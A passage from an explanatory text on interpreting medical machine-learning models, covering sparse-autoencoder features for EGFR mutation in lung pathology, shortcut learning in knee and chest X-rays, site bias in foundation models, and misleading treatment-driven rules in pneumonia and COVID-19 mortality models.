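2. The SAE rewrites the embedding using at most 30 of its 40,960 features. About 10,000 features are active in more than 0.1% of patches, and the rest hardly ever are.
3. The researchers raise one feature and leave the others alone. The SAE's decoder turns the edited list back into an embedding.
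4. A diffusion model called Emb2Img draws a patch of tissue to match the new embedding. It works like a text-to-image generator, but takes an embedding instead of a written prompt.

The edit in the third step is simple addition. If $\hat{z}$ is the rebuilt embedding, $w_j$ the list of decoder weights for feature $j$ and $\delta$ the amount by which the researchers raise that feature, the new embedding is

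$$\hat{z}' = \hat{z} + \delta\,w_j$$

For example, if a feature's weights are (0, 0.6, 0.8), raising it by 2 adds 1.2 to the second number and 1.6 to the third. Repeating this with increasing values of $\delta$ gives a series of pictures in which the feature becomes steadily more prominent.

Two pathologists named the features. They first looked at the real patches where a feature was strongest and described what those patches had in common. For subtler features, they also studied the generated series.

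Like other counterfactuals, these pictures can change several things at once, because Emb2Img may also draw whatever usually accompanies a feature in real tissue. In a model that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes, raising one influential feature added both tumour cells and lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), so the pictures can't show which of the two affected the model's output. The pathologists also belonged to the research team, and Kim and colleagues do not report testing the names blind, as was done in Monza for tumour cells beside fat.

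### Turning features off

The same method can remove a feature. Slices of tissue sometimes crease during preparation, and a model can learn to use the creases as a shortcut. To find the features that represent these folds, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 1,000 patches with artefacts and 1,000 clean ones. They then checked the features the classifier relied on with Emb2Img and found that five of them produced folds in images.

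Next, they deliberately built a flawed tumour detector by training it on data in which folds appeared mostly in normal tissue. On similar data, it found 99.0% of the tumour samples. When they reversed the pattern, so that folds appeared with tumours, it found only 61.2%. Setting the five features to zero raised this to 95.0% without retraining.

This is a large improvement, but the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves and knew what to remove. A hospital would first have to discover which artefact its model relied on. The researchers also report only sensitivity, so we don't know how many healthy samples the corrected detector would misclassify as tumour.

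Kim and colleagues also propose using such edits to simulate treatments. They turned up lymphocyte features in the slides of 76 breast cancer patients, and a survival model then predicted a lower risk of death. They call this an in-silico trial of a therapy that gives patients large numbers of their own immune cells. What it demonstrates is that the survival model associates lymphocytes with longer survival. The model could have learned this association even if adding lymphocytes did nothing for patients. (The published p-value, about 4 × 10⁻³¹, also does not fit the published test statistic, which for two groups of 76 gives about 0.0005.)

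### The two hobnail features

To rank the features by their influence on the EGFR classifier, the team used integrated gradients. Ordinary gradient attribution, which Goodfire used on its Alzheimer's model, asks how the score would respond to a slight change in a feature's present value. Integrated gradients averages that response over the whole path from zero to the present value. If $c$ is the list of feature values and $G$ the classifier's score, then

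$$\text{IG}_j = c_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G(\alpha c)}{\partial c_j}\,d\alpha$$

Suppose a score increases by the same amount as a feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays flat. When the feature is at 2, changing it slightly doesn't affect the score, so its ordinary attribution is zero. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying that by the feature's value of 2 gives 1, the amount the feature added to the score.

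The researchers checked the lymph-node model's feature ranking by switching features off. Removing the top five changed the model's answer from "tumour" to "normal" in over 80% of the patches it had called tumour. For the EGFR classifier, they instead reported how strongly the top two features correlate with the mutation.

Both features showed hobnail cells, which have a narrow base and bulge into the open space of a gland. When the researchers increased the first feature, Emb2Img generated more hobnail glands along with the tissue around them. The second feature was more specific and produced a lining of dark, elongated cells. In real patches, its cells had tapered, pointed tips.

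Across 530 TCGA patients, the correlation with EGFR mutation was 0.189 for the first feature and 0.330 for the second. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains:

$$0.189^2 \approx 0.036 \qquad 0.330^2 \approx 0.109$$

The features therefore explain about 4% and 11% of the variation in mutation status. These percentages understate how well the features distinguish tumours with the mutation from those without it, because a correlation with an uncommon yes-or-no outcome is rarely high. If 15% of the tumours had the mutation and the feature values followed bell curves, the correlations would correspond to AUCs of about 0.65 and 0.76. Even so, neither feature predicts the mutation well enough for a doctor to choose a drug based on it.

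The team selected the features because a classifier trained on TCGA tumours relied on them, then measured the correlations in the same collection, so the correlations are also not an independent test. This selection can hardly explain a p-value as low as the second feature's (6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵), but the first feature's (1.3 × 10⁻⁵) would narrowly fail a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 features. That correction is probably too strict, since the team did not choose the features by testing all 10,000 against the mutation. The finding still needs validation in independent cohorts, as Kim and colleagues agree.

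Smoking is a possible confounder. EGFR mutations are more common in non-smokers. If hobnail cells are too, these cells may partly indicate a patient's smoking history, which the doctor already knows.

### Gene activity in two patients

The researchers also looked for a biological explanation in spatial transcriptomics data, which record gene activity at many spots across a slice of tissue. The first feature was stronger where certain immune-related genes were more active, and its correlation with *EGFR* activity was 0.29. The second feature had a correlation of about 0.41 with the activity of genes such as *ACE2* and *PROX1*. Kim and colleagues connect these results to changes in the shape and polarity of the tumour's lining cells.

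The data cover 7,505 spots from only two patients. They help show which genes are active near hobnail cells in these two tumours, but they provide very little evidence about whether the same holds in other people, or whether the pattern differs between tumours with and without the mutation. High activity of the *EGFR* gene also does not mean that the gene is mutated. The immune genes do fit the generated pictures, which suggest that the first feature covers the surrounding tissue as well as the hobnail cells.

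### Earlier reports of hobnail cells

The association between hobnail morphology and EGFR status was in print by 2010, although Kim and colleagues write that pathologists had not previously recognised it. Ninomiya and colleagues wrote about hobnail cells and EGFR mutation in the journal *Lung Cancer* in 2009. The review *Is the epidermal growth factor receptor status in lung cancers reflected in clinicopathologic features?* (2010) listed the hobnail cell type among the "good predictors" of the mutation and suggested that patients with such features might benefit from EGFR drugs. A Chinese study, *Relationship between histopathologic characteristics and epidermal growth factor receptor mutation* (2015), reached a similar conclusion.

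Other pathologists had reported related findings in different terms. Okada, Shimmyo and colleagues (2010), in *Predictive advantage of a cell type classification for pulmonary adenocarcinoma*, sorted tumours into five cell types, including hobnail. *EGFR mutation is specific for terminal respiratory unit type adenocarcinoma* (2005) used a broader category, named after the smallest airways and air sacs. Okudela (2018) describes the cells in this category as club-shaped, which suggests some overlap with hobnail cells.

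| Study | Tumours | What pathologists recorded | Result for EGFR mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EGFR mutation is specific for terminal respiratory unit type adenocarcinoma* | 195 | Terminal respiratory unit type | Present in 61% of this type and 13% of others |
| Okada and colleagues | 223 | Five cell types, including hobnail | Cell types reflected differences in mutation frequency |
| *Relationship between histopathologic characteristics and epidermal growth factor receptor mutation* | 72 | Hobnail, columnar or polygonal cells | Associated with hobnail cells |
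| Wang and colleagues | 139 | Hobnail cells present or absent | Present in 63% with hobnail cells and 72% without |

The 2005 figures give a correlation of about 0.41, higher than for either PICASSO feature. The comparison is rough because half of the 2005 tumours had the mutation, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, and because the category also depends on protein stains. But it shows that pathologists already had a visible sign of EGFR mutation at least as informative as the one extracted from the model.

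Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend. It was not significant (p = 0.28), but their counts give an odds ratio of 0.66 (95% confidence interval about 0.31 to 1.41), so a strong positive association in their patients is unlikely. The choice of tumours may explain part of the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues excluded mucinous tumours, whereas the 2015 study included them and found that they almost never had the mutation. If pathologists count such tumours as non-hobnail, hobnail cells will look like a better predictor of the mutation. The association was therefore reported earlier than Kim and colleagues' paper implies, and it is less certain.

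Parts of the work seem to be new. The classifier had no prior information about hobnail cells, so its use of them is new evidence, from a different set of patients, that they are associated with EGFR mutations. Kim and colleagues may also be the first to show which visible features an EGFR classifier relies on. Their distinction between a feature with pointed cells and one that includes the surrounding tissue could be useful if pathologists can reproduce it. Pathologists found the association with hobnail cells long before the classifier did, whereas in colon cancer pathologists and a network found nearly the same marker in the same year.

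### How to check whether a finding is new

A claim of novelty can be about the pattern, its association with a disease, the way of measuring it or the proposed mechanism, and each needs a separate check. Kim and colleagues call the hobnail shape "classical", so only the association could have been new.

The first check is a literature search that combines the plain name of the pattern with the disease or mutation. "Hobnail" and "EGFR" both appear in the abstracts of the 2010 review and the 2015 study, so a short search should find both papers. The 2015 article is in Chinese, which is a reason to search beyond full texts in English.

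A search also has to cover older and related terms. Someone who looked only for "hobnail" would miss the 2005 study of the terminal respiratory unit type. The 2010 review discusses "bronchioloalveolar carcinoma", a term that lung specialists dropped in 2011. A language model could help by listing synonyms, and *Glyph* has shown that an AI agent can screen hundreds of thousands of papers for known markers.

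Looking up the papers that cite a known article can find work that a keyword search misses. For the hobnail shape, Kim and colleagues cite a 2000 paper whose first author is Takehisa Hashimoto. It appeared before researchers discovered EGFR mutations in lung cancer, so it could not have mentioned the link. But a later paper by Okada and colleagues, including Hashimoto, cites it and discusses EGFR in the abstract. A list of papers that cite the 2000 article would have led to the Okada paper.

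Specialists outside the team should see the pattern before anyone calls it new. Kim's team included pathologists, but a pathologist can recognise a hobnail cell without knowing the literature on its genetics. The researchers could send a few typical patches to several lung pathologists and ask what they call the pattern and what they expect it to indicate. The second question matters more here because hobnail cells already had a name.

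## Knee X-rays, pain and beer drinking

The Osteoarthritis Initiative is a public collection of data, including knee X-rays, from several thousand Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Two teams trained the same type of network, a ResNet-18, on these X-rays. One team predicted patients' pain and concluded that doctors' standard grading of the images misses physical causes of pain. The other predicted whether patients avoided beer, to warn how easily such networks can mislead. Both networks predicted better than chance, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a network's predictions reflect a discovery or a shortcut.

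### Training on pain instead of grades

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade misses something inside the knee.

A network trained to reproduce the grade would miss whatever the grade misses. Emma Pierson, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues therefore trained theirs to predict patients' own pain scores instead (*Nature Medicine*, 2021). The scores come from a questionnaire and range from 0 to 100, where lower means more pain. The researchers trained and developed the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients, and tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 others. Each observation was one knee at one visit.

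In the test set, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on average. The researchers used regressions to compare patients with equally severe X-rays, measuring severity first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's score.

| Severity measure held constant | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of the gap accounted for (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
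| Standard grade | 9.7 points | 9% (3–16%) |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% (33–56%) |

The network also explained more of the pain gaps by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%) than the grade did. If surgeons used its score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%, though the researchers call this analysis speculative. Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well, since the network's score explains 16% of the variation in pain and the grade 10%.

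The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network uses. Nineteen features that radiologists already record, including the grade, explain 73% of the variation in its scores. But adjusting for them left the association between the score and pain unchanged, so they do not account for what the score adds. When the researchers covered parts of an X-ray one at a time, covering the joint and its surroundings changed the prediction most. That is reassuring, but like a saliency map, it shows only where the signal is.

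### Beer and refried beans

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health published their experiment in *Scientific Reports*. They used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites, according to *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025). The AUC was 0.73 for predicting who avoided beer and 0.63 for predicting who avoided refried beans. ZME Science reports these figures as accuracies of 73% and 63%, but accuracy is a different measure. The researchers called the exercise a "parlour trick" and did not believe that either habit shows in a knee.

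However, the X-rays reveal a lot about the patient and the clinic. ZME Science reports that networks could identify a patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. Sites differ, for example, in where they place labels and how they black out patients' details. In NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024), the researchers explain that the network could also recognise the scanner model, which is linked to the city, which in turn is linked to diet.

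Sex alone could produce much of the result. Suppose half the patients are men, and 60% of the men but 30% of the women drink beer. A network that detects only sex would predict beer drinking with an AUC of 0.65.

Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that when the team removed variables such as the site or the manufacturer, the models picked up other patterns. They could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers caution that detecting a variable does not prove that a model uses it for another task. The experiment therefore shows which shortcuts are available in these images, but not how much each contributed to the beer prediction.

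### How two hospitals create a false marker

An invented example shows how a difference between sites becomes a marker. Hospital A is a specialist centre where 400 of 1,000 patients have a disease, compared with 100 of 1,000 at Hospital B. Hospital A's scanner leaves a bright strip along the edge of 90% of its images, and Hospital B's leaves one on 10%, whether or not the patient is ill.

| | Sick patients with the strip | Healthy patients with the strip | AUC of the strip |
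|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 360 of 400 (90%) | 540 of 600 (90%) | 0.50 |
| Hospital B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 370 of 500 (74%) | 630 of 1,500 (42%) | 0.66 |

The strip does not predict disease within either hospital, but in the combined data the odds of disease are almost four times as high in patients whose images have it. Analysing each hospital separately would expose the error. Matching would too: if equal numbers of sick and healthy patients were drawn from each hospital, 74% of both groups would have the strip. Holding back a random fifth of the patients for testing would not expose it, because they would come from the same two hospitals. The strip would also fail to predict disease at a third hospital whose scanner leaves it on every image.

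*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) describes a cancer-detection network that had an AUC of 0.945 on mammograms from two sources combined, but only 0.838 and 0.892 on the separate sources. When the researchers retrained it with cancers and non-cancers sampled equally from both, the combined AUC fell to 0.920, but the separate ones rose to 0.861 and 0.918. The original network therefore had the higher combined AUC even though it was worse at finding cancer within each source.

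### Checking the pain score

The clinical centre is also an obvious possible confounder in the pain study. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, identified the centre from Osteoarthritis Initiative X-rays with over 95% accuracy, and found that patients' characteristics and outcomes differ between centres.

Pierson's team had already tested for this by training the network on four of the five sites and testing it on the fifth, with each site held out in turn. All the patients in each test came from one site, so recognising the site could not help, and the strip in the invented example would have failed. On average, the score still explained 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7%.

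But sex, weight and race are visible in X-rays from every site, so the team adjusted for site, visit, age, sex, body mass index, smoking, drinking and several other factors. A one-point difference in predicted pain corresponded to a 0.94-point difference in reported pain before the adjustment and a 0.77-point difference after it. The score also tracked reported pain more closely than the grade did within each of four weight categories.

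Black patients reported more pain, so a network that only recognised race would seem to account for the racial gap in pain even if it measured nothing about the knee. However, the score still predicted pain after adjustment for race, income and education (0.83 points). The team also ran a stronger test by training a network without any Black patients, so that it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. This network still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did.

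Networks trained on diverse sets of the same size achieved 4.9 times as much on average. Pierson and colleagues take this as evidence that diverse training data help a network find causes of pain that the grade misses. That may be right, but some of the improvement could also come from the networks learning to recognise race, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers can also train a network on a label that should be unpredictable. The Vancouver team that studied retinal photographs used shuffled labels, which are a good test for overfitting but a poor one for shortcuts, because shuffling also destroys the label's links with sex, site and scanner. Even a network that relies entirely on shortcuts will fail on shuffled labels and so appear sound. Beer drinking keeps those links, so it is a much stricter comparison. The beer network reached an AUC of 0.73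 on these images without any plausible sign in the knee, so an above-chance prediction of pain would have been weak evidence by itself. A useful next step would be to put the beer network through the same held-out-site test and adjustments as the pain network.

The pain score has not passed the last check, a test on external data. All five sites belong to one study, and Pierson and colleagues say that their findings need validation in independent populations. Even that validation might not rule out the possibility that the network detects posture. The patients stood with their knees bent for the X-rays, and people in pain may stand differently, so the network could predict pain at any hospital without having found a cause of it. There is good evidence that these X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade leaves out, but weaker evidence that this information describes damage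 inside the knee. Finding out would require extracting the pattern.

### COVID-19 chest X-rays

Posture misled networks during the pandemic, when several teams published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model from similar data. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Disease rates were therefore 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, the most extreme version of the two-hospital example.

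When the researchers tested the network on X-rays from Valencia, Spain, it lost half its predictive performance. They then trained a network on the Valencia images, where both groups came from the same region, and it also did badly on outside data. Simpler models had the same problem.

Saliency maps highlighted the lungs but also the image edges and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the letters on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in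 positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. Although these results come from individual images, they are more direct evidence of what changes the model's predictions than saliency maps are.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that external validation can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. Signs of treatment can also be a shortcut of this kind. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a network for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on those without. Doctors use drains to treat collapsed lungs, so this shortcut would probably help at most hospitals, though it would not help patients who still need a diagnosis.

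Some checks for shortcuts can be run before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each built to detect only one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. These networks could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* describes a simpler check for heart tracings, which is to try predicting heart attacks from only the machine's brand, software version, location and cart number.

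Such checks are still not routine. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, a COVID-19 study from 2026, reports an external test but acknowledges not checking for shortcuts by masking markers, borders or areas outside the lungs.

### Shortcuts in current foundation models

Recent audits give little support for the idea that foundation models depend less on any one hospital's equipment because they learn from far more varied data. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), researchers tested ten models of tissue slides and could predict the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) puts the accuracy for the centre at 93% to 99% for all but one model. By the auditors' measure, biological features outweighed those tied to the medical centre in only one model, and only marginally.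 This was Virchow2, the source of the hobnail features in lung cancer.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can contain information about the hospital without relying on it. But the pathology audit also traced the mistakes of classifiers built on these models to similarities with images of other cancers from the same centre. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), training that made embeddings less sensitive to the scanner also improved prediction of EGFR mutations in lung cancer, so information about the scanner seems to have hindered prediction in this case.

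In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) tried to predict the scanning site of brain MRIs from the embeddings of two pretrained models. In one group of 546 people, the models scored 0.948 and 0.926, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No prediction of age, sex or autism scored above 0.41. An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, scored 0.956 for site, and the raw scan, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, scored 0.95, so the site information was already in the scans. Rahbar recommends repeating every such test on an untrained model and on the raw input, because otherwise researchers may credit pretraining with something that was already easy to detect in the data.

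Deleting the site information may not be enough to fix a model. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) tested eight ways of representing brain scans on an easy task, recognising which of four types of MRI scan an image was. All eight succeeded within each dataset, but most failed on a dataset left out of training. Two models pretrained on many organs transferred well, while two designed for the brain did no better than an untrained network. Four methods of removing the dataset's traces did not help. Luu and Tuchinov found that most models represent the difference between scan types differently for each dataset, so a rule learned on some datasets does not carry over to the next. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital therefore does not prove that a model relied on a shortcut.

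High benchmark scores are not conclusive evidence either, because some models can achieve them without using the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that general-purpose models kept more than half of their accuracy on medical image questions when the images were removed. A small model trained only on the text of questions and answers beat both the leading models and human radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark.

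## Misleading rules from pneumonia and COVID-19 records

People can draw false conclusions even from a model they can read directly. In one such model, asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients from dying. Another predicted the prognosis of COVID-19 patients from three blood tests but failed on patients in other countries. Both patterns were present in the hospital records. The asthma pattern arose from how doctors had treated the patients, and the COVID-19 pattern arose from when laboratories had taken the samples. These causes differ from the image shortcuts in the knee and chest X-rays.

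### How asthma came to look protective

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. They had the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on 4,352 held-out patients. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

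One of the eight was a program that learned rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and the blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, predict low risk". In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) made its predictions more cautious by penalising it more heavily for calling a patient low-risk who then died than for the reverse error. With a penalty 30 times as large, the rules put 1,521 test patients (35%) in the low-risk group, and only 15 of them died.

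*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. The project's members, who included doctors, knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below average. A hospital that used the rule to decide who could stay at home would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

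Invented figures show how treatment can reverse an association. Suppose the patients in all four groups arrive with equally severe pneumonia:

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, early intensive care | 900 | 54 | 6% |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| No asthma, early intensive care | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| No asthma, ordinary care | 900 | 99 | 11% |

Patients with asthma die more often than other patients under either kind of care. But their overall death rate is lower, at 7.4% compared with 10.3%, because most of them get the better care. If the hospital trusted the overall figures and gave all 1,000 asthma patients ordinary care, 200 would die instead of 74.

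Testing on held-out patients could not reveal this error, because they had received the same care as the training patients. The whole project depended on the assumption, stated in the 1997 paper, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but this assumption fails for patients with asthma.

There is little published evidence for this famous story. The papers from 1995 and 1997 list asthma among the inputs but do not mention the rule. Caruana and colleagues described it two decades later and gave no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care. The explanation cannot be checked against the data, because the 46 variables do not include treatment. Another possible explanation is that doctors admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia. The association itself is not in doubt, since Caruana and colleagues found it again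 in the same records with a newer model.

### Reading the curves of an additive model

The newer model is a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each measurement. Caruana and colleagues used a version called GA2M, which also has terms for pairs of measurements:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, $x_j$ is a measurement such as age, and $f_j$ is a curve learned from the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. GA2M builds its curves from many small decision trees, so they can bend or jump. The software fits the single curves first, then searches for pairs of measurements that explain some of what those curves leave unexplained. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible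 pairs.

Each curve shows a measurement on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the log odds of death on the vertical axis. A positive contribution raises the predicted risk. For example, a baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds roughly 0.35 and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1, which brings the total to −0.85, or a risk of about 30%. A heat map shows the contribution of a pair of measurements. In the one for age and cancer, risk rose with age in patients without cancer, but was highest in the youngest patients with cancer.

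This readability did not reduce accuracy. GA2M had an AUC of 0.857 on the held-out patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is much harder to read.

The curves also revealed oddities in the records. The heart-rate curve had no data between 40 and 120 beats a minute, because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. Patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measurement, had a lower predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order this test for people who look healthy. If so, part of the model's accuracy comes from the doctor's first impression of the patient.

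Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients sought help earlier or received more aggressive treatment. Nobody on the 1990s project had noticed either pattern, even though some of its models were readable, so readability alone does not ensure that people will question every term in a model.

### Whether to delete the term

Anyone who distrusts the asthma term in a GA2M can delete it or redraw its curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not change the average prediction. The 1990s researchers could have made a similar change to their logistic regression by altering one weight. They could also have retrained their neural network without the asthma variable or without the asthma patients.

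The researchers decided not to use the network because it might have learned other misleading patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Rejecting the network meant giving up some predictive performance. Its AUC was 0.86 on one pneumonia dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, though the gap was about 0.02 on the dataset with 14,199 patients.

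Whether the asthma term is an error depends on what the model is for. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, calls the asthma association "a true pattern in the data". A hospital should keep the term if it wants to forecast deaths among its inpatients under present care. To decide whom to admit, it needs to know what would happen without that care, and the records don't contain this information.

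Deleting the asthma term is also an incomplete repair, because it leaves the model with no added risk for asthma, which in the invented example nearly doubles the risk under ordinary care. Redrawing the term requires someone to supply a number from outside the data. If researchers remove the asthma variable and retrain the model, related variables such as wheezing may take over part of its effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing any variable can change the remaining curves in this way.

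Editing a model to correct a misleading rule will probably lower its score on held-out records too, the usual test of accuracy, because those records still contain the treatment pattern.

In slides from a talk, Caruana (2017) imagines a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and argues that it is unsafe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. That seems a sensible minimum for a model used to decide who gets a hospital bed. But experts can only correct what they recognise as wrong, and an expert who deleted every surprising term would also delete any real discovery. Doctors could easily reject the asthma rule because they already had good reasons to think the opposite, but they have no such knowledge to judge a pattern that medicine has not described, such as the slur in the heart tracings.

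Better data would resolve more questions than editing the model can. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues pointed out that randomising pneumonia patients to home or hospital would be unethical, because some very ill people would be sent home. They proposed instead to randomise doctors to receive the model's advice or not, then compare deaths, serious complications and the number of patients treated at home. Such a trial would test the model's effect on care without requiring anyone to withhold a hospital bed.

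### Jumps at round numbers

The age curve in the pneumonia model has two small jumps, at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may reflect retirement, which could change people's activity, insurance and how soon they see a doctor. The second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact, since estimates are less certain at that age. A smooth curve fitted to the same data missed this kind of detail.

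Benjamin Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues later searched for such effects deliberately in *Death by Round Numbers* (2022). They describe sudden changes in the risk of death at round-number values of laboratory tests, where doctors tend to start or intensify treatment. Treatment rules can explain these changes better than biology can, because the body has no reason to change abruptly at a round number. Suppose 20% of patients die when a test result is just below 5, and 15% when it is just above. Patients just above 5 are about as ill as those just below, or slightly sicker, so a treatment that starts at 5 plausibly explains the drop.

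Lengerich and colleagues also found risk curves that fall where they would be expected to rise. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, yet patients with moderately raised creatinine had a higher risk of death than patients with severely raised levels. The researchers see this as a possible sign that doctors undertreat moderate cases. Taken at face value, the curve would suggest that very high creatinine is protective, as asthma seemed to be.

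Although the pattern is misleading about disease, it is useful because it suggests a claim about treatment that researchers can test. A jump in the curve doesn't prove that claim, because curves made from decision trees can step up or down by chance, and staff may round the values they record. To confirm the explanation, researchers would need to show that treatment changes at the same threshold.

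### Three blood tests for COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, Li Yan and colleagues in China published *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020). They started with blood tests from 485 patients in Wuhan and a method called XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They used it to rank the tests by importance, then trained a single small tree on the top three:

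1. If lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release, is 365 units per litre or more, predict death.
2. Otherwise, if C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, is below 41.2 milligrams per litre, predict survival.
3. Otherwise, predict survival if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of the white blood cells, and death if they do not.

The other extraction methods aim for this kind of finding. Any hospital can apply it without a computer, and all three tests are plausibly connected with severe disease. Yan and colleagues reported an accuracy above 90%. According to *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction*, they reported 94% at seven days before the outcome.

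The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only 13 of the 110 test patients died and predicting survival for everybody would have been right 88% of the time. With so few deaths, the rule's ability to detect them is also very uncertain. Retraining the same kind of tree 1,000 times on random splits of the training patients produces trees that detect anywhere from 8 to all 13 of the deaths. About 45% of the training patients had died, far more than among COVID-19 patients in general, so a tree trained on them will tend to predict death too often elsewhere.

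Dutch, French and American teams then tested the rule on their own patients. Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, describes the rule's performance on outside datasets as limited and suggests overfitting as a cause. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* reports that the rule failed validation in the Dutch patients.

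The same paper tested whether the three markers would work with new weights by fitting a model to LDH, C-reactive protein, lymphocyte count, age and sex in a group of Italian patients. The AUC was 0.91 in that group, between 0.80 and 0.88 at three time points in a second group, and 0.60 in a third. The 95% confidence interval for the third group was 0.45 to 0.75, so the model may have done no better than guessing there. Poorly chosen thresholds therefore cannot be the only problem.

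The paper contrasts the original Chinese patients with "Caucasian" ones, but the groups differ in more than ancestry, because hospitals vary in whom they admit, how they treat patients and when they take blood. In an intensive care unit, for example, many patients who survive probably have an LDH above 365, and the first step of the rule would predict death for all of them.

### Why the last blood sample is the easiest

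The timing of blood samples was a problem even within the Wuhan data. Most patients had several samples, and the main test used the latest complete one. For a patient who died, this sample could come from the final day, when organs were already failing. For a survivor, it tended to come shortly before discharge, when the patient had recovered. The rule therefore had to separate patients close to death from patients ready to go home.

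Two invented patients, each in hospital for 15 days, show the effect:

| | At admission | Last sample |
|---|---|---|
| Patient who dies | LDH 320, C-reactive protein 30: rule predicts survival | LDH 600: rule predicts death |
| Patient who recovers | LDH 380: rule predicts death | LDH 220, C-reactive protein 5: rule predicts survival |

The rule predicts both patients' outcomes correctly from the last sample but incorrectly at admission, when the prediction would have been most useful. A doctor also can't know which sample will be the last until the patient has died or gone home.

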